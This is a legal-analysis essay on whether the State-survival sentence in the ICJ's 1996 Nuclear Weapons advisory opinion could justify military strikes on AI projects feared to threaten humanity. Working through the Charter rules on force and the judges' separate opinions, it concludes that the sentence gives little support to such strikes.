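# Does the ICJ's State-Survival Exception Support Using Force to Protect Humanity from AI?

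## The 1996 opinion and the argument drawn from it

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is an advisory opinion, an answer from the United Nations' principal court to a legal question from a UN body. Advisory opinions carry authority but do not bind States. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a State to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. On 8 July 1996, fourteen judges replied that such use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that they could not say whether it would be lawful or unlawful for a State acting in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. Both statements are in paragraph 105(2)E. The one about survival is usually called the State-survival exception, although lawyers dispute whether it is an exception at all.

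The exception has an obvious attraction for anyone who thinks that artificial intelligence could end the human species. Some researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone or take control from humanity for good. On their view, a company or government that tries to build it puts every State in danger at once. If the law has no answer when one State may perish, it is tempting to think that it has none here either. No author appears to have set out the whole of this argument for AI, so what follows is a reconstruction:

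1. The Court left the law open where a State's very survival is at stake.
2. Humanity's survival weighs at least as much as the survival of one State.
3. An AI project could threaten humanity's survival.
4. Therefore force against such a project, where nothing less would stop it, is not clearly unlawful.

Lawyers often argue like this, from a lesser case to a greater one (*a fortiori*), and the argument seems to apply here in two ways. Humanity is more than any single State, and a conventional air strike on a data centre is far less horrific than a nuclear bomb, so a court unable to condemn the bomb ought to find the air strike even harder to condemn. But the argument depends on why the judges left the nuclear question open. If they did so because of something peculiar to nuclear weapons, nothing carries over to AI, however much larger the stakes.

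The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Getting from "not clearly unlawful" to "lawful" requires a further claim about what States may do when a court declares a *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). This report examines that claim first, then the remaining premises one at a time, and, near the end, the proposals people have made for using force against AI projects.

### The Charter rules on force

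Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, bans members from threatening or using force against another State's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The Court considered this ban alongside the two cases in which the Charter allows force. Article 51 preserves a State's inherent right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Article 42 allows the Security Council, a body of fifteen States, five of which hold a veto, to take military action to maintain or restore peace.

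A State acting in self-defence must need force to meet the attack, and it must use no more than the attack calls for. These requirements, necessity and proportionality, come from custom, the settled practice that States accept as law. The Court had confirmed them ten years earlier in a case between Nicaragua and the United States. Higgins (1996), one of the judges, explained in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* that proportionality depends on what it takes to repel the attack, and the response need not be the same kind of act as the attack. The State must also report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and the Council keeps its power to step in.

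These rules show why someone who favours force against a foreign AI project would reach for the 1996 opinion at all. Bombing a data centre on another State's territory is force against that State. Without the Security Council behind it, the attacker has only Article 51 to stand on, and it is hard to describe the training of an AI model as an armed attack. The ordinary rules look unpromising, so the sentence about survival has to do the work. (A government that shuts down a laboratory at home needs none of this. Article 2(4) concerns relations between States, and the Court likewise put aside the use of nuclear weapons inside a State's own borders, since no State had raised it.)

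In paragraph 47 the Court held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. The European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026) is partly about this finding, because leaders of nuclear-armed States are making such threats again. The Court's finding would also apply to a government that threatened to bomb another State's AI project unless it was closed.

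All of this belongs to the law on the use of force, which determines whether a State may fight. Humanitarian law is a separate body of rules on how a State may fight once an armed conflict exists, and it binds both sides no matter who started the conflict. The parties may never target civilians, and they may not use weapons that they cannot direct at military targets alone. They also may not cause enemy soldiers more suffering than a legitimate military aim makes unavoidable.

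An operation must satisfy both the law on resorting to force and humanitarian law. A state with every right to defend itself still commits a breach if it deliberately bombs civilians, and sparing civilians does not make aggression lawful. The Court applied this principle to nuclear weapons in paragraph 42, where it said that force that is proportionate as self-defence must also meet the requirements of humanitarian law. It had already said in paragraph 39 that a legitimate purpose under the Charter does not make an unlawful weapon lawful. Much of the trouble with paragraph 105(2)E arises because it is unclear how its second sentence relates the two bodies of law.

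### What the General Assembly asked

The request began with the World Court Project, a campaign launched by associations of lawyers, doctors and peace activists. The campaign could not put a question to the Court itself, so it persuaded States to ask, first through the World Health Organization and then through the General Assembly (McNeill, 1997, *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*). McNeill had argued the case for the United States, which did not want the Court to answer. The judges found, by eleven votes to three, that they had no jurisdiction to answer the World Health Organization's question.

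The Assembly adopted its question on 15 December 1994. In English it asks whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance permitted under international ...". The French version has *en toute circonstance*, which some read as asking whether it is permitted "in every circumstance", and anyone would answer no to that. The Court did not dwell on the difference. It thought the real aim was clearly to find out whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is legal or illegal. Twenty-eight States sent written statements and twenty-two spoke at the hearings in the autumn of 1995.

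In either language, the Assembly was asking about a weapon, not about when a State may go to war or what it may do to save itself. Higgins complained that in the survival sentence the Court was declining to answer a question nobody had asked it.

Several States wanted the Court to refuse the request. The United States argued that the question was too vague and abstract and would draw the Court into speculation. The Court replied that it could apply the legal rules without writing "scenarios" or studying different types of nuclear weapon, but added that whether it could give a complete answer was an entirely different question. The exchange is a little odd in hindsight, because the uncertainty at the end of the opinion is partly about scenarios and types of weapon. Higgins called the Court's approach inconsistent because it had rejected the complaint that the question was too vague, then pleaded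 uncertainty of law and fact on the key issue.

### Why the Court could not decide

Before applying any rules, the Court described in paragraph 35 what makes nuclear weapons unlike others. They produce far more heat and blast, their radiation is powerful and lasting, nobody can contain their effects in space or time, and they can cause genetic damage to people not yet born. The Court wrote that they have "the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". This is awkward for the argument about AI, because the Court treated the survival of humanity as something the use of force puts at risk, not as a reason for using force.

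The judges then looked for a rule specific to nuclear weapons and found no treaty or custom that bans their use outright, so they turned to humanitarian law. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all accepted that this law covers nuclear weapons. The dispute was over what it implies for their use.

The United Kingdom answered that the legality of using nuclear weapons depends on the particular use. It gave the examples of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area, where few civilians might die. In paragraph 94, the Court replied that no State making this argument had specified the circumstances that would justify such a use or addressed the risk that a small exchange would escalate into a large one. The Court therefore found that it lacked a sufficient basis to rule on the argument.

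Other States held that no use could ever be lawful, because nuclear weapons cannot spare civilians or confine their effects to lawful targets. In paragraph 95 the Court agreed with much of this, writing that the use of such weapons "seems scarcely reconcilable" with the requirements of humanitarian law. But it did not have enough before it to conclude with certainty that their use would break that law in every circumstance. Up to this point, the judges hesitated largely because they lacked evidence about limited nuclear use.

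In paragraph 96, the Court added that it could not lose sight of "the fundamental right of every State to survival", and so of the State's right to defend itself under Article 51 when its survival is at stake. It also could not ignore the policy of deterrence, which an appreciable part of the world had followed for many years and under which States discourage attack through a credible readiness to use nuclear weapons.

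The Court also noted that nuclear powers had attached reservations to their promises not to use these weapons against the nuclear-free zones in Latin America and the South Pacific, or against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the Latin American zone, for instance, the United Kingdom reserved the right to reconsider its promise if a member of the zone committed aggression with a nuclear power's support, and France reserved its full right of self-defence. No party to the Latin American treaty objected.

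In paragraph 97, the Court said that, given the law as a whole and the facts it had, it could not reach a definitive conclusion on whether a State may lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its own survival is at stake.

Of this reasoning, only the right to survival could apply to AI as well as to nuclear weapons. In paragraphs 94 and 95, the Court doubts whether any nuclear weapon can comply with humanitarian law, and nobody has that doubt about an ordinary guided bomb. Deterrence and the reservations are decades of State practice with nuclear arms, and States have no comparable practice of attacking AI projects or reserving the right to do so. The Court tied the right to survival to self-defence under Article 51 in the same sentence that invokes it.

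A defender of the argument can answer that survival was the decisive ground, since the Court mentioned it first and called it fundamental. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), two of the seven judges who voted for paragraph 105(2)E, Shi and Ferrari Bravo, also denied that deterrence had legal value. Shi considered it a matter of policy that could not legally support a rule on nuclear use. If those two judges thought the law was unsettled, their reason was presumably something other than deterrence.

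This reply is fair but limited. The Court did not say how much weight it gave each consideration. Higgins found it very hard to understand which part of the law the majority thought uncertain. She wrote that self-defence is among the best-developed areas of international law, and she thought humanitarian law very well developed too. Paragraphs 96 and 97 can be read to mean that the right to survival alone left the law unsettled, but nothing in the text requires that reading.

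### The reply and the votes

Paragraph 105 contains the formal reply. The judges first voted thirteen to one, with Judge Oda against, to answer the Assembly's request. Their answer has six parts.

| Part | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2B | No treaty or custom comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11 to 3 |
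| 2C | Nuclear force that is contrary to Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful | Unanimous |
| 2D | The threat or use of nuclear weapons should also comply with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2E | Such threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict; the Court cannot say definitively whether this holds in extreme self-defence, with a State's very survival at stake | 7 to 7, with the President's casting vote |
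| 2F | States must pursue in good faith, and conclude, negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

No judge dissented from the requirements to comply with the Charter and humanitarian law (2C is discussed later as a possible limit on the exception), but the judges split evenly over what those requirements together imply. They could split evenly because one of the Court's fifteen seats was vacant. The President breaks ties under the Court's Statute, so Mohammed Bedjaoui, as McNeill put it, in essence voted twice. McNeill also observed that an opinion generally has more influence the larger its majority, and this was the smallest possible majority.

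The vote count is misleading, though, because the judges had to accept or reject both sentences of paragraph 105(2)E together. It understates support for the sentence on general illegality, but not for the one on survival. Judges Shahabuddeen and Koroma voted against the paragraph but accepted its finding of general illegality, apart from the word "generally". Judge Weeramantry also voted against it, and thought nuclear weapons were always illegal. Counting these three and the seven who voted in favour, ten of the fourteen judges regarded nuclear use as unlawful at least in general. Vice-President Schwebel, who voted against the paragraph for quite different reasons, called the finding of general illegality "not unreasonable".

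The seven judges who opposed the paragraph were not united either. According to the Court's summary, Weeramantry found it far too permissive. He thought no credible legal system could contain a rule that legitimised destroying the civilisation it belongs to. Koroma reached the same conclusion. He objected that the Court had made its answer depend on the survival of the State when the question was about the weapon, and he feared that States willing to use nuclear weapons would now judge their own case.

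Shahabuddeen wanted the Court to give a definite answer. In his dissent, published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), he reasoned that nuclear weapons, if lawful at all, can be lawful only in an extreme case of self-defence where a State's survival is at stake. If he was right, the Court left nearly all of the Assembly's question unanswered when it declined to decide that case.

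Schwebel and Judge Guillaume thought the paragraph too restrictive because it withheld a permission they believed the law already gave. Schwebel pointed to the Gulf War, in which Iraq may have held back its chemical and biological weapons because of what it took to be a nuclear threat. He considered that threat eminently lawful, but he thought nuclear use could not be lawful if it killed many millions and left much of the earth uninhabitable. Guillaume held that international law cannot deny a State the use of nuclear weapons if using them is its ultimate means of survival.

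Judge Oda believed that the Court should never have taken the request, and he saw its equivocation in paragraph 105(2)E as proof. Judge Higgins objected to the lack of legal reasoning and to the Court declaring the law unclear at all. She doubted that either the Court's formula or a finding that using nuclear weapons is illegal in all circumstances would best protect mankind.

The judges in favour were also divided. Judge Fleischhauer would have gone further and recognised nuclear weapons as a possible last resort for a State under attack whose existence is in danger. Judge Ranjeva hoped that no court would ever have to decide a case along the lines of the survival sentence.

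The premise that the Court left the law open is true of its formal reply, but it describes what at most half of the judges thought about the state of the law. All the judges who voted against the reply, except Oda, believed that the law could supply an answer, although they disagreed about which. Fleischhauer, who voted for the reply, believed this too, making seven of the fourteen judges.

### The wording of paragraph 105(2)E

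The Court's sentence on State survival is about nuclear weapons. A State that attacked a data centre would almost certainly use conventional weapons or a cyber operation, and the Assembly had asked about neither. The Court did not say that force which may be lawful with nuclear weapons must also be lawful with less destructive ones, though one can argue that this follows.

The sentence is also limited to "an extreme circumstance of self-defence". Danger alone, however great, does not put a State in that circumstance, because self-defence under Article 51 requires an armed attack.

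The survival at stake must also be that of a State. The Court did not mention humanity here, although paragraph 35 shows that the judges had the fate of all civilisation in mind. The two versions of the finding differ slightly, which may matter later. In paragraph 97, "its very survival" refers to the State that uses the weapon. Paragraph 105(2)E refers to "the very survival of a State", which leaves room for a State that defends an ally but still covers only the survival of States.

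Higgins asked whether "generally", in the sentence on illegality, referred to numbers or to different types of nuclear weapon, or hinted that extreme self-defence might excuse a breach of humanitarian law. She found no answer in the paragraph. The survival sentence is an exception to humanitarian law on the last reading, but may not be one on the others.

The other expression is "the current state of international law", which limits the finding to the law as it stood in 1996. According to the European Leadership Network, the survival case remains unresolved thirty years later and is the very scenario nuclear-armed States rely on to justify deterrence. But the law has changed since 1996. There is now a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and many of its supporters believe it is helping to close the gap left by the unresolved case. Anyone relying on that gap should allow that it may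 be narrower today, at least for nuclear weapons.

In paragraph 104, just before the formal reply, the Court explained how to read it. The reply rests on "the totality of the legal grounds" in paragraphs 20 to 103, each to be read in the light of the others, and grounds that do not reappear in the formal reply keep all their importance. Paragraph 105(2)E itself begins "It follows from the above-mentioned requirements", referring to the requirements of the Charter and of humanitarian law just above it. Anyone who cites the survival sentence alone as authority for force outside Article 51 is therefore reading it in a way the Court expressly warned against. Whoever relies on the sentence must also apply paragraphs 38 to 44, including the ban on force, the requirement of an armed attack and the duty to report to the Security Council.

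## What it means that the Court gave no answer

The argument for using force against an AI project starts from the premise that the Court left the law open where a State's survival is at stake. That could mean only that no court has settled the matter, or it could mean that no law prohibits a State from acting. A government that wants to bomb a data centre needs the second claim, which is much stronger. Several judges expected readers to infer the second claim from the first, and they disagreed sharply about whether that inference is justified.

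### A gap, a conflict or missing facts

A court may fail to reach an answer because no rule covers the case, or because one rule permits what another forbids and the court has no way to rank them. The rules may also be clear while the court lacks the facts it needs to apply them. Not everyone would call missing facts a *non liquet*. Higgins thought the label fitted the 1996 opinion because the poor evidence about supposedly "clean" and "precise" nuclear weapons was not the Court's only reason for giving no answer.

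These differences matter to anyone who hopes to rely on the Court's silence. If the law has a gap, States might be free to act, assuming they may do whatever no rule forbids. If two rules conflict, States are not free even on that assumption, because one rule prohibits the act even though another seems to permit it. If the Court lacked the facts to decide, the law is unchanged, and the next case will have its own facts.

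In paragraph 97, the International Court of Justice (1996) relied on both "the present state of international law" and "the elements of fact at its disposal", and it repeated both grounds in the formal reply. It did not indicate whether either ground alone would have been enough.

The factual ground is easier to trace. The Court had little evidence about limited nuclear use, partly by its own choice. In discussing proportionality in paragraph 43, it saw no need to measure the risk of escalation or to find out whether any tactical nuclear weapon is precise enough to limit that risk. These facts have no bearing on an air strike against a data centre. An AI case would raise its own factual doubts, such as how likely a model still in training is to kill anyone. Those doubts would give a court more reason to hesitate, but they would not establish a right to attack.

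It is harder to tell what the Court thought was wrong with the law. Some States had argued that the Court could not answer the General Assembly without legislating. The International Court of Justice (1996, para. 18) replied that they were assuming the existing law was "devoid of relevant rules", and it rejected that assumption. This suggests that the Court did not see a gap in the law, although in the same paragraph it described the judges' task as ascertaining "the existence or otherwise" of applicable rules, which leaves some room for finding none.

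In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui (1996) described the problem in two ways. In one passage he described a conflict, a head-on collision between a State's right to survive and the basic rules of humanitarian law, neither of which can be reduced to the other. In another he described a gap, in which one rule has already died and its successor does not yet exist. Since his casting vote carried the paragraph, an advocate can hardly be confident that the problem was a gap, the only one of the three diagnoses that could help.

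### The permissive reading

Guillaume (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume*, drew the conclusion that an advocate of force would want. He took paragraph 105(2)E to mean that the law gives States no guide in extreme self-defence, and reasoned that States therefore "remain free to act as they intend". In his view, it followed "implicitly but necessarily" that a State may resort to nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. He voted against the paragraph because the Court had not recognised this explicitly, but he called his opinion separate rather than dissenting because he thought the Court had recognised it implicitly.

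He inferred freedom from silence by using the Lotus principle, the idea that States may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The principle takes its name from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The judges found no rule that barred the prosecution and held that Turkey had not broken international law. They reasoned that the rules binding States come from their own free will, so nobody may presume restrictions on their independence.

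*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) cites a much older version of the idea from Herodotus. King Cambyses of Persia asked whether he could marry his sister. His advisers replied that they could find no law allowing it, but that another law undoubtedly allowed the king to do what he pleased.

Guillaume had better evidence than that. He pointed out that treaties on particular weapons, from the 1967 treaty on nuclear weapons in Latin America to the 1993 convention on chemical weapons, are all written as prohibitions. He quoted a 1963 judgment in which a Tokyo court treated new weapons as lawful until international law bans them. He also relied on paragraph 52 of the 1996 opinion, in which the Court said that the illegality of certain weapons "does not result from an absence of authorization" and that States express this illegality through prohibitions.

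But he made two arguments, and they do not fit together well. Before he argued from the law's silence, he had argued from Article 51. The Charter preserves self-defence as an inherent right, he wrote, and no legal system could take from its subjects the right to defend their own existence, so a State doing so has something like an absolute defence in criminal law. If he was right about this, the law is not silent, because it contains a rule that favours the State.

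An advocate of strikes on AI projects would have to choose between these arguments. The argument from survival is conditional because it concerns a State exercising its right of self-defence. The argument from silence is easier to apply to AI because it needs only the absence of a prohibition. But Article 2(4) is such a prohibition, and it covers bombing another State's territory. Guillaume, who took the Court's silence to leave States free to act, did not extend that freedom to force outside the Charter. He fully endorsed part 2C of the reply and wrote that States can obviously use nuclear weapons, "or indeed" any weapons, only under the conditions the Charter sets, in particular those of Article 51.

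The Court also did not adopt the Lotus principle. Some States had invoked it to criticize the word "permitted" in the General Assembly's question, which seemed to imply that they needed permission. There was a suggestion to replace the word with "prohibited". Other States doubted that the 1927 Lotus statements still carried authority or applied to such a different case. The Court avoided this dispute in paragraph 22. The nuclear powers before it had accepted, or at least had not disputed, that international law restricts their freedom to act, so the Court considered the argument about "permitted", and the related questions about burden of proof, to be "without particular significance".

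### Whether States need authorisation

Shahabuddeen saw that readers might combine the Court's silence with the *Lotus* judgment. They could then take the Court to mean that using nuclear weapons might sometimes be lawful and that each State may decide for itself when it is. This was one of his reasons for refusing to support the paragraph.

He also denied that a *non liquet* was possible here, because the law supplies an answer even if it contains nothing on nuclear weapons. In that case it neither prohibits nor authorises their use, so States have a right to use them if the Lotus principle is sound, and no such right if it is unsound or out of date.

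This argument shows that a gap in the law gives nobody any freedom until one adds a default rule. It does not quite show that the Court had an answer available, because the answer depends on which default rule is in force, and the Court declined to enter that dispute in paragraph 22. A default rule also does not help when two rules already apply and conflict, as in the collision Bedjaoui describes. Still, the point weakens the argument about AI, because an advocate who relies on the Court's silence must also defend the Lotus principle, and must do so for acts far graver than the criminal trial in Turkey that the Lotus case concerned.

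Shahabuddeen thought the *Lotus* principle fails for such acts. He wrote that, at least in a case of this kind, a State needs authorisation under international law, and "the mere absence of prohibition is not enough". He was thinking of nuclear war, which could destroy neutral countries along with the combatants and put an end to the States for which international law exists. He also sketched three ways the Court could have accepted the *Lotus* principle and still ruled against nuclear use. One was to hold that an act which might destroy neutral States cannot count as self-defence, and that Article 2(4) therefore forbids it.

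Shahabuddeen's demand for authorisation is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, where the Court found no rule that makes the legality of nuclear weapons, or of any others, depend on "a specific authorization". He nevertheless thought that part 2A of the reply, where the Court stated that no such authorisation exists, implied his view to some extent. Guillaume read part 2A together with paragraph 52 and concluded that it was of no interest to the General Assembly.

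Guillaume's is the more convincing interpretation of the opinion, since the Court mentioned nuclear weapons by name when it rejected the requirement of specific authorization. Shahabuddeen can still rely on the word "specific". The Court did not rule out that States might need some more general authority, and he had found no authority of any kind.

The dispute over paragraph 52 is about weapons, which States have usually regulated by banning particular kinds. To use force at all, however, a State needs authority from Article 51 or from the Security Council. Paragraph 52 therefore does not help a State justify bombing a data centre with ordinary explosives, because the legality of the explosives is not in question.

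Shahabuddeen's principle might be more useful to opponents of superintelligence than the survival sentence is. If building superintelligence could end civilisation, then by his reasoning a State cannot defend the project merely by pointing out that no treaty forbids it. Opponents could therefore argue that the project is unlawful, though this would be a bold argument, since he was a single dissenting judge writing about nuclear weapons. The argument would not justify bombing the project, because one State's breach of the law does not in itself entitle another to use force. If the bombing risked a war between nuclear powers, the State responsible would, by the same reasoning, also have to show that the law authorised it.

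### The restrictive reading

When President Bedjaoui explained his casting vote, he predicted that some people would read paragraph 105(2)E as allowing nuclear use in exceptional circumstances, and that some would "inevitably" resurrect the *Lotus* judgment. He had supported the paragraph only because he understood it differently. He wrote that the Court's inability to go further did not mean it was "leaving the door ajar" to recognising nuclear use as lawful.

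He gave two reasons for not applying *Lotus*. First, the judgment came from a time when international society had few institutions and the law did little more than let sovereign States coexist. Since then, States have accepted obligations owed to the whole international community and peremptory norms, from which no departure is allowed, and built organisations through which they cooperate. Second, he thought the two courts had done different things. In 1927 the judges found no prohibition in the law and so allowed Turkey to act, whereas the judges in 1996 did not feel able "to give a signal either way" and did not infer from the uncertainty that States were free to act.

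On this view, the opening sentence of paragraph 105(2)E still applies in full, so using nuclear weapons is generally unlawful. The Court did not decide whether there is an exception, and nobody may act as though it had found one. Judge Ranjeva seems to have voted on a similar understanding. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Ranjeva* (1996), he wrote that the Court's opinion confirmed the illegality of nuclear weapons, and he worried that the survival sentence might make the rule less clear.

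Without Bedjaoui's deciding vote, there would be no survival sentence to cite, which makes it awkward to use the sentence for a purpose he expressly rejected. But one judge's declaration is not the opinion of the Court, and Bedjaoui acknowledged that the judges who voted with him no doubt each had their own interpretation. One of them was Fleischhauer, who accepted nuclear weapons as a possible last resort.

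The restrictive reading also has a limit. Bedjaoui insisted that the Court had found nuclear use in extreme self-defence neither legal nor illegal, so he cannot be cited for either a prohibition or a permission. He denies only that a State may treat the lack of a ruling as a ruling in its favour. That is enough to rule out basing a permission to use force against AI on the Court's inability to decide.

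### Whether the Court should have answered

Higgins did not believe that the law was open. A *non liquet*, she wrote, "is no part of the Court's jurisprudence". The Court had declined to answer questions before, but for other reasons, such as judicial propriety or a defect in procedure. She quoted Shabtai Rosenne, an authority on the Court's practice, who found that none of those refusals was due to a deficiency in the law. She also quoted the ninth edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise, which accepts that a clear and specific rule is not always available but maintains that lawyers can determine every international situation "as a matter of law".

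She then rejected the possible excuses for the Court's silence. The lack of a disarmament treaty could not explain it, because international law does not consist only of total prohibitions. The broad wording of humanitarian law could not explain it either, because judges exist to work out what general principles mean and apply them to particular situations. She doubted that any rules conflicted, but thought that a conflict would not excuse the Court anyway. Many legal rules seem to pull in different directions. For example, states may not use force but may use it in self-defence, and they must keep their treaties but may end them on certain grounds. A judge has to decide which rule prevails in the case at hand and give reasons, which is not legislating, because both rules already exist.

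Koroma agreed with Higgins that the law was adequate, although they differed over what it required. In his dissent, he wrote that there was considerable law on the matter and that it was "sufficiently clear and precise" for the Court to make a definitive finding (International Court of Justice, 1996).

If these judges were right, the survival sentence is evidence about the fourteen judges who sat in 1996 and says very little about the law. A later court could answer the question that this one left unanswered. An advocate who adopts Higgins's view can no longer claim that the law is open and must argue that, properly applied, it favours force. That argument might succeed, but paragraph 105(2)E would not support it.

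*Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin* (1996) is the fullest defence of the Court's decision not to answer. Vereshchetin accepted that the paragraph indirectly admits a "grey area" in the law. Scholars had long debated whether a court may declare a *non liquet*. Lucien Siorat concluded in 1958 that a court is sometimes obliged to, and Julius Stone wrote in 1959 that nobody had yet produced evidence that fully supported the supposed ban on doing so. But Vereshchetin pointed out that this debate was mainly about disputes between States, where the parties need a binding decision. In an advisory opinion, he argued, the Court's task is to state the law as it stands, and if the law is incomplete, the Court should say so and not try to fill the gap.

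Shahabuddeen anticipated this argument and said the type of proceedings makes no difference, since the same law applies in advisory and contentious cases. He has a point about the law, but Vereshchetin's argument is about the judges' duty to fill gaps in it, and the type of proceedings may well affect that duty. Even so, Vereshchetin's argument defends only the Court's conduct and gives States no extra freedom.

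Vereshchetin conceded that the Court could plausibly have deduced a complete ban on nuclear weapons "by inference, implication or analogy", but he thought the Court was right not to. The States that called on it to be courageous had also insisted that it must not legislate. States had banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty, which suggested that they wished to deal with nuclear weapons the same way. He also doubted that a rule deduced by judges would have much authority or effect while States were so fundamentally divided.

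All of this counts against the argument about AI, which also relies on inference and analogy. It starts from the case the Court left undecided and extends it to a different danger, kind of target and weapon, on a matter where States have agreed on even less. If analogy was too weak to derive a ban on nuclear weapons from humanitarian principles, it is hard to see how it could derive permission to attack laboratories from the absence of a ruling.

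Vereshchetin also quoted Hersch Lauterpacht, a former judge of the Court and a firm opponent of the *non liquet*. Lauterpacht accepted that apparent indecision in an advisory opinion can be better than "a deceptive clarity". He wrote that it leaves room for discretion, by which he meant the discretion of the body that requested the opinion. In 1996 that body was the General Assembly, not a single government deciding on its own to launch an attack.

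Vereshchetin compared a total ban on nuclear weapons to an unfinished building that the States themselves must complete, and many of them have since tried. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Court's finding that no comprehensive ban existed, together with the duty to negotiate disarmament, led to a General Assembly resolution in 2016 and then to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. States adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021.

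The nuclear-armed States have not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so it does not bind the States that matter most. Still, Vereshchetin would have recognised the treaty as a use of the Court's silence. People who fear superintelligence could likewise argue that uncertainty in the law is a reason to negotiate a treaty on AI.

The Court's silence has also had less welcome effects. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* distinguishes the common ground among the judges from the narrow majority, which arguably increased uncertainty about how international law applies. This uncertainty is useful to anyone who has already decided to act and wants a legal text to cite.

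### What an advocate can do with an undecided question

The Court did not decide whether a State may use nuclear weapons to save itself, so its opinion is not a precedent for either answer. An argument from a lesser case to a greater one needs the lesser case to be settled. If the Court had permitted this use, an advocate could argue that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly when all States are in danger.

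A careful advocate might make a weaker claim, that if the Court could not condemn nuclear self-defence, nobody can confidently condemn an air strike on an AI project. This inference would hold if the strike were at least as easy to justify as nuclear self-defence in every respect that matters to its legality.

The comparison fails in an important respect because the Court was uncertain only about the use of nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence. That uncertainty would carry over only to a case that raised the same doubt, and an air strike that is not self-defence does not raise it.

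A simple way to test a legal brief that relies on paragraph 105(2)E is to remove the survival sentence and see which rule still justifies the attack. If Article 51 does, and its conditions are met, the government does not need the sentence. If no rule does, the sentence cannot justify the attack either, because the Court could not conclude whether such force would be lawful or unlawful, and the State whose data centre was destroyed could cite the same sentence.

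## Whether the exception covers the decision to use force or only the weapon

The State-survival exception might relax the ban on force in Article 2(4), so that a State whose existence is in danger may strike before anyone has attacked it. Or it might relax only humanitarian law, so that a State already entitled to defend itself may, as a last resort, use a weapon that this law would otherwise prohibit. Anyone who wants to bomb a foreign AI project needs the first version and would get little help from the second, because nobody has launched an armed attack and Article 51 gives no right to act without one. Most of the argument for force therefore depends on which rule the Court meant, and the opinion is clearer about this than its reputation suggests.

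### Self-defence as a condition

In part 2C of the reply, all fourteen judges found that nuclear force is unlawful if it is contrary to Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. They included Guillaume, who thought the law allows nuclear weapons as a State's ultimate means of survival, and Weeramantry, who thought it never allows them. The finding makes no exception for a State in danger of extinction. If the majority had meant the survival sentence in part 2E to release States from Article 51, they would have contradicted their own finding in part 2C.

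The reasoning behind part 2C applies to all weapons. The International Court of Justice wrote in paragraph 39 that the Charter's provisions on force "apply to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". It repeated the point for necessity and proportionality in paragraph 41, and for the duty to report to the Security Council in paragraph 44. It therefore does not help an advocate that part 2C mentions only nuclear weapons and that a strike on a data centre would use ordinary bombs.

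Paragraph 96 supports the advocate's case slightly more. The Court refers to every State's right to survival, "and thus its right to resort to self-defence". The word "thus" suggests that self-defence is one consequence of a more basic right, which might have others, such as a right to act against dangers that are not attacks. But the Court drew only that one consequence, and added that the State must act in accordance with Article 51.

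The same part of the opinion also weighs against justifying an attack as a reprisal or threatening force instead. If a government broke international law by allowing a reckless AI project on its territory, and another State bombed the project in retaliation, the bombing would be an armed reprisal in peacetime. The Court noted in paragraph 46 that such reprisals "are considered to be unlawful". In paragraph 47, it said it would also be illegal to threaten force to make another State "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". An ultimatum demanding that a country abandon its AI programme looks rather like this.

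The Court's general test for a threat is whether the force threatened would itself be lawful, which again depends on Article 51. The advocate may reply that the judges were thinking of States that bully others for advantage. Preventing extinction may be different, but the same test would still apply.

### Higgins's reading of the survival sentence

If the survival sentence does not suspend the Charter, the Court must have been unsure about something else. Higgins worked out what it was by elimination in paragraphs 27 to 29 of her dissent.

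The Court had accepted that the Charter does not in itself make every use of nuclear weapons illegal. She first considered a use that meets the conditions of Article 51 and complies with humanitarian law. Such a use breaks neither body of law, so the Court "can hardly be saying" that it does not know whether the use is lawful. The uncertainty must therefore concern the situation that the Court had called general, in which using nuclear weapons violates humanitarian law. On her reading, the Court could not decide whether such a use might still be lawful because the State is acting in extreme self-defence and in conformity with Article 51.

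Combined with parts 2C and 2D of the reply, her reasoning yields four cases:

| Ground for using force | Is humanitarian law respected? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither self-defence nor Security Council authority | Yes or no | Unlawful under part 2C |
| Self-defence | Yes | Lawful, unless a treaty on nuclear weapons forbids it |
| Self-defence, with no State's survival at stake | No | Unlawful under part 2D |
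| Extreme self-defence, with a State's survival at stake | No | The Court could not decide |

The judges were uncertain only about the last row of the table. A State that uses force before any armed attack and without Security Council authorization falls in the first row, on which the judges were unanimous. Greater danger does not change which row applies, because danger matters only once the State is acting in self-defence.

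This undermines the comparison between a nuclear bomb and an air strike. A limited conventional strike is probably easier to reconcile with humanitarian law, but the Court hesitated only over force that breaches that law, and a strike that spares civilians does not. Such a strike is lawful without any exception if it is an act of self-defence, and otherwise unlawful however few people it kills. A strike might also breach humanitarian law because the data centre is a civilian object, but the State would still have to show that it was acting in self-defence before the last row could apply.

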